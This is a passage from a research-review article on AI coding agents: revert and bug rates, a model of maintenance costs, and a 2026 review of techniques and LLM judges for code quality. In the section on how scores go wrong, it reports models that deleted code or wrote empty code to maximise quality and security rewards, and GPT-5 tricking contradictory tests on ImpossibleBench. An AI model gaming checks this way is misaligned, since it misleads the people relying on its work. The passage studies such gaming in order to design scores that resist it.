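Other studies find larger differences between AI tools than between AI and people. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for 90 days each. The revert rate, the share that projects apparently undid, was 11.5 per cent for human work, 6.1 per cent for Codex and 14.5 per cent for Devin. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate. However, Kraishan counted a pull request as reverted if any revert touched its most-changed file, so some of those reverts may have undone somebody else's work.

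*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that projects reverted Claude Code's commits 32 per cent less often than human commits, but reverted commits by OpenHands, another agent, 34 per cent more often than human commits. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to contain a change that later led to a bug. People may give agents easier or better-defined work, so these comparisons don't show whether agents or humans would do better on the same task.

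### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence on rework from the internal records of a software company whose developers used Cursor and later Claude Code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of all pull requests as AI-written.

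The share of pull requests that the company later reverted and the rate of follow-up fixes both stayed flat. This is reassuring about the typical change, but at constant rates, the total number of reverts and fixes still rises in proportion to the number of changes. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew an estimated 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests overall. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old defects or new ones.

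Some of the added work fell on reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while automated reviews became much more common. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, an increase that was not statistically significant. Older repositories may be the better test of maintenance, though they also used older technology.

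The company's developers had access to much newer models than the early Cursor adopters did, but the data end before the current generation. The study also did not record how many hours developers spent on maintenance.

### Shore's model of upkeep

In *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, James Shore uses a hypothetical model to show how added maintenance could cancel a gain in coding speed. He assumes that each month spent writing code creates 10 days of maintenance over the following year and 5 days in every year after that. Under these assumptions, a team working without AI spends more than half its time on maintenance after 31 months.

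Suppose the team has 10 days a month left for new code, about half of its working time. It adopts an AI tool that doubles the code the team writes in those 10 days.

| Scenario | Upkeep in the next year from those 10 days | Output falls back to its level before AI after |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 days | – |
| Twice the code, same upkeep for each piece | 10 days | 19 months |
| Twice the code, twice the upkeep for each piece | 20 days | 5 months |

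The last two rows use Shore's results for a team that adopts AI in its 36th month. If the new code takes as much work to maintain as the old, then by month 86 the team's monthly output drops below what it would have been without AI. To avoid this, Shore argues, a team that writes twice as much code needs code that takes half as much work to maintain.

That conclusion is too pessimistic for the middle scenario. The team's monthly output falls because it has more software to maintain. Under Shore's assumptions, though, its total output never falls behind that of a team without AI, because it has built the same things sooner. Its total eventually falls behind only if each piece of code takes more work to maintain.

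Xia and Miller found an overall rate of change that was 11 per cent higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. That is closer to the middle scenario than to the last one. But the model measures time rather than changed lines, and a changed line could represent a minute's work or a day's.

The model also assumes that AI speeds up only the writing of new code, but Shore notes that AI could speed up maintenance too. If it halved maintenance time, a team could write twice as much code without spending more time maintaining it. Agents already made nearly half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines in the projects Xia and Miller studied, although a commit history doesn't show how much human time those fixes took.

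## Can quality scores be trusted? A review and re-test of 2026

Shore's model gives companies a reason to train agents to write code that costs less to maintain. That training needs a target score, but an accurate score can become inaccurate once people optimize for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In Chapados and colleagues' experiment, for instance, agents brought erosion close to zero mainly by splitting up long functions.

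In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam reviews 628 studies, published between July 2021 and October 2026, on making model-written code more maintainable, faster or more secure. Kadam also re-tests many of their techniques on the same models, giving each technique the same budget of model calls.

### What the studies left out

Of the 628 studies, 526 checked whether the code still worked, but only 70 (11 per cent) measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Studies that made code more secure, for example, rarely reported whether the code also became harder to read. Only 17 per cent used human evaluation.

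The studies reported that 561 of 737 techniques improved their target. Of those, 257 also made the code more correct, and 143 had no effect, mixed effects or a negative effect on correctness. The studies did not report the effect on correctness for the other 161. These counts are approximate. Claude Opus 5.5 extracted them under Kadam's review, and a second person who checked a sample disagreed with about a fifth of the recorded effects.

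### How scores go wrong

Kadam collects examples of techniques that raised a score without improving the code. Wadhwa and colleagues built CORE, a system in which a language model proposes several revisions of a piece of code, an analyser discards those that fail its checks, and a second model ranks the rest. Human reviewers rejected 55 per cent of the revisions that satisfied the analyser CodeQL.

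Islam and colleagues had models revise code in response to several metrics, and some of the models deleted the code. The empty result scored 100 per cent on the Maintainability Index, which deducts no points when there is no code.

Reinforcement learning can make such tricks habitual. In this kind of training, a model writes many answers, a program gives each one a reward, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the highly rewarded ones. When Yao and colleagues rewarded only quality, their model learned to write empty code or comments. PurpCode reports that models trained for security learned that writing no code is always secure.

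Agents can also game tests. ImpossibleBench uses tests that contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by ignoring its instructions or tricking the tests. GPT-5 passed this way on 76 per cent of the tasks in one part of the benchmark.

These cases show that gaming happens, but not how common it is in ordinary work. Several come from deliberately extreme set-ups, such as one where the reward had no term for correctness.

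### Best-of-n sampling

Many techniques for improving code call the model several times, for example to criticise a draft and then rewrite it. Comparing the result with a single answer is unfair, because extra calls can help even without the technique. Best-of-*n* sampling is a simple way to use extra calls, in which the model answers the same request *n* times and a program ranks the answers and keeps the best.

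Suppose a model writes clean code one time in five. If it answers four times, the chance that at least one answer is clean is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. A technique that makes four calls and produces clean code half the time is better than a single answer, but worse than asking four times and keeping the top-ranked answer, provided the ranking can recognise clean code.

Kadam's ranking program discards answers that fail the example tests in the task, then picks the remaining answer with the fewest warnings from three analysers, weighted by type. It doesn't use the hidden tests. The main experiment compared this baseline with nine other techniques on up to four models, using budgets of 1, 4, 8 and 16 calls. Each configuration ran three times. The table shows some of the results for Google's Gemma 4 31B, all with four calls except the single answer. Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge.

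| Technique | Warnings per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge's grade (1–5) | New contest problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 | 27.7% |
| Instruction to write good code | 24.7 | 8.9 | 4.03 | 28.1% |
| Model criticises and revises its own code | 24.6 | 9.2 | 4.21 | 26.2% |
| Separate reviewer role | 23.1 | 8.8 | 4.16 | 28.8% |
| Analyser loop | 10.2 | 9.0 | 3.94 | 28.5% |
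| Reinforcement learning | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 | 28.1% |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 | 29.1% |

The instruction and the trained model were both used together with selection of the best of four answers. Without that selection, the instruction increased warnings on all four models, by 4 to 7 per 1,000 lines. The instruction asked for quality in general, whereas the prompts that reduced erosion on SlopCodeBench listed specific faults to avoid.

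### Fewer warnings, but not better code

In the analyser loop, the model receives up to three warnings at a time and tries to fix them. It keeps a revision only if the example tests still pass and the number of warnings falls. For every model, the loop produced code with 61 to 64 per cent fewer maintainability warnings than a single answer.

The judge nevertheless graded the loop's code below best-of-four on all four models. But on three of them, it rated the loop's code above a single answer, so the loop probably helped a little, though far less than the drop in warnings suggests. Two human raters placed the loop's code 0.14 points below best-of-four, within the margin of error of 0.26.

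A measure can be good for comparing ordinary code and still be a poor target for optimization. Across 440 pieces of code, the number of warnings had a correlation of −0.81 with Kadam's own ratings of readability and maintainability, so code with fewer warnings usually got better ratings. But when the loop cut Gemma's warnings to about half the number left by best-of-four, neither the judge nor the human raters saw a matching improvement.

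Selecting among answers can also exploit a faulty score, even without training. When the baseline chose from 16 answers instead of one, Gemma's warnings fell from 26.5 to 13.4 per 1,000 lines, but its score on HumanEval+, an older set of short programming problems, fell from 96 to 91 per cent. Kadam suggests that the ranking more often picked minimal programs that passed the example tests but failed the hidden ones. The smaller Gemma model's answers also became less correct, but those of Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did not.

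Most of these measurements come from short Python programs, so they may not apply to agents working in large repositories. Kadam did test the techniques' effect on pass rates on DeepSWE. The analyser loop lowered the pass rate for 11 of 13 models. Claude Opus 5.5 had the largest drop, from 75.2 to 66.2 per cent, but many of the other drops were small enough to be chance. Kadam did not measure how the techniques affected the maintainability of those repositories.

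### Sixty-six techniques against one baseline

Kadam also ran 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, choosing the most cited and those with the largest reported gains. By simple comparison of scores, 51 improved their target over a single answer. Only CodeChain, which has a model build programs out of reusable modules, beat best-of-n on its main target by more than the margin of error. Twenty-two did clearly worse, and 43 were too close to call. Luck alone would produce about two clear wins in 66 comparisons, so CodeChain's result is weak evidence that it is better than best-of-n.

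In this comparison, best-of-n made an average of 4.19 calls per task, while the specially trained models typically made one and the prompting techniques about two. Kadam therefore repeated the comparison with a baseline closer to each group's usual number of calls. The number of techniques ahead on all their target measures rose from 16 to 19, but Kadam did not test whether the individual leads were significant. The conclusion that most published gains come from extra calls still holds, though some of the 43 close results may reflect modest improvements.

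Only 15 of the 66 techniques aimed to improve maintainability. The results for the 29 security techniques show more clearly that a score can improve when the quality it is meant to measure does not. Compared with best-of-n, 23 of them reduced the warnings from a rule-based security detector, but only six increased the share of programs that passed both functional and security tests.

### Do better models write better code?

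Among 13 current models, those that solved more new contest problems also wrote code with fewer maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines (a correlation of −0.96) and earned higher grades from the judge (0.90). The pattern also appeared on repository-level benchmarks, where pass rates on DeepSWE had a correlation of 0.91 with FrontierCode scores and −0.97 with erosion on SlopCodeBench.

This is the best evidence so far that people choosing between models can use pass rates as a rough guide to quality. But three of the models solved between 10 and 18 per cent of DeepSWE, while the other ten solved between 55 and 77 per cent. If FrontierCode scores split the models in the same way, the correlation would be about 0.9 even if the two benchmarks' rankings of the ten stronger models were unrelated. FrontierCode also gives zero to patches that fail its tests, so some of the agreement comes from its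 scoring rule.

The correlations therefore support choosing a strong model over a weak one, but they do not establish that the highest-scoring of several strong models writes the most maintainable code. GPT-6 Sol, for example, scored high on SlopCodeBench but wrote heavily eroded code.

Security is a larger exception. On SusVibes, a benchmark of repository changes with security tests, the stronger models' task pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests.

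### How well LLM judges agree with people

Kadam compared the judge's grades with people's as well as with the analysers' results. The judge's agreement with Kadam's own grades was 0.74, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. An engineer also graded 383 of the same 440 pieces of code, and the engineer's agreement with Kadam was 0.63. The judge's agreement with the average of the two human grades was 0.70.

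An average rating is easier to agree with than an individual's, because averaging cancels some of each person's quirks, so these figures don't establish that the judge is more reliable than a person. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) addresses this problem by reporting agreement separately for different levels of human consensus, which provides a human baseline. Another limitation is that Kadam's human raters all worked at one company.

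The results are still far better than the near-zero correlation for Python readability in the evaluation Kadam cites. A stronger judge and a rubric with written examples of each grade may explain the improvement.

Judges tend to do best on narrow questions with checkable answers. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge decided whether a reported security flaw matched a known one. Two security researchers agreed on all 50 sampled reports, and the judge agreed with them on 48. *ProjDevBench* (2026) used a judge to check whether submitted projects broke explicit requirements. The judge agreed with the majority of human reviewers 85 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

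A judge's success on narrow questions is only limited evidence that it can answer the much broader question of whether a design will make later changes easier. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, describes SWE-Judge, which grades patches, but only on whether they behave correctly, which tests can often check. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) argues that good correlations with human scores have not proved that judges can safely replace human reviewers.

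#### Known biases

A judge that makes random mistakes on 15 per cent of patches may still rank agents fairly over hundreds of tasks. A consistent bias is a bigger problem because a model can learn to exploit it.

Length is the best-known example. According to Kadam, general-purpose judges favour longer answers, and judges prefer longer explanations of code, whereas developers prefer shorter ones. Kadam used judges whose grades are adjusted for length. Judges may also favour the first or last answer they see, and answers from their own model. To check for self-preference, Kadam added GPT-6.1 Sol as a second judge. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same rank as the Opus judge had, but the two rankings of the 13 models differed enough that neighbouring models could swap places.

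*Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes judges as sensitive to the model used, the task format and the prompt design, and notes that smaller or open models often accept incorrect code. A benchmark's ranking may therefore change when its judge or prompt changes, even if the agents stay the same.

### Making a score harder to game

The simplest protection is to give no credit for quality unless the code passes its tests. An empty program then scores zero, however tidy it is. In a study Kadam reviews, Blyth and colleagues had a model fix analyser warnings but rejected any revision that scored worse on tests and warnings combined. The share of programs with security warnings fell from 45 to 13 per cent, while the pass rate rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

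Such a gate depends on the quality of the tests. Kadam cites a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, 28.5 per cent of which had tests that accepted an incorrect patch. Better tests are possible. An independent judge disputed 1.4 per cent of DeepSWE's verdicts, compared with 32.4 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's. Designers can also check their grading in advance by trying to pass with bad solutions, as FrontierCode's maintainers do.

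A designer should then use several measures that fail in different ways. Rewards based only on analysers push models towards short or empty code, while judges tend to favour length, so a trick that raises one score may lower the other. The measures must also be independent. Kadam's main warning count came from SonarQube, which took in reports from the same analysers that drove the loop, so the count could not show whether the loop had improved anything those analysers did not check. Averaging the measures into one number would hide disagreements between them, so it is better to publish them separately and have people review a sample of the code.

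At least one measure should stay out of training. If the grading method is public, a company can train on its own tasks with the same analyser or a similar judge, even when the benchmark's tasks are private. The designer could hold back a different judge, a new set of structural checks or, at greater cost, a later change that another agent has to make to the code.

A quality measure becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if it is kept secret. A company that submits ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best score will tend to pick a version that benefits from the measure's errors. Benchmark designers can slow this down by limiting submissions and replacing the hidden measure from time to time.
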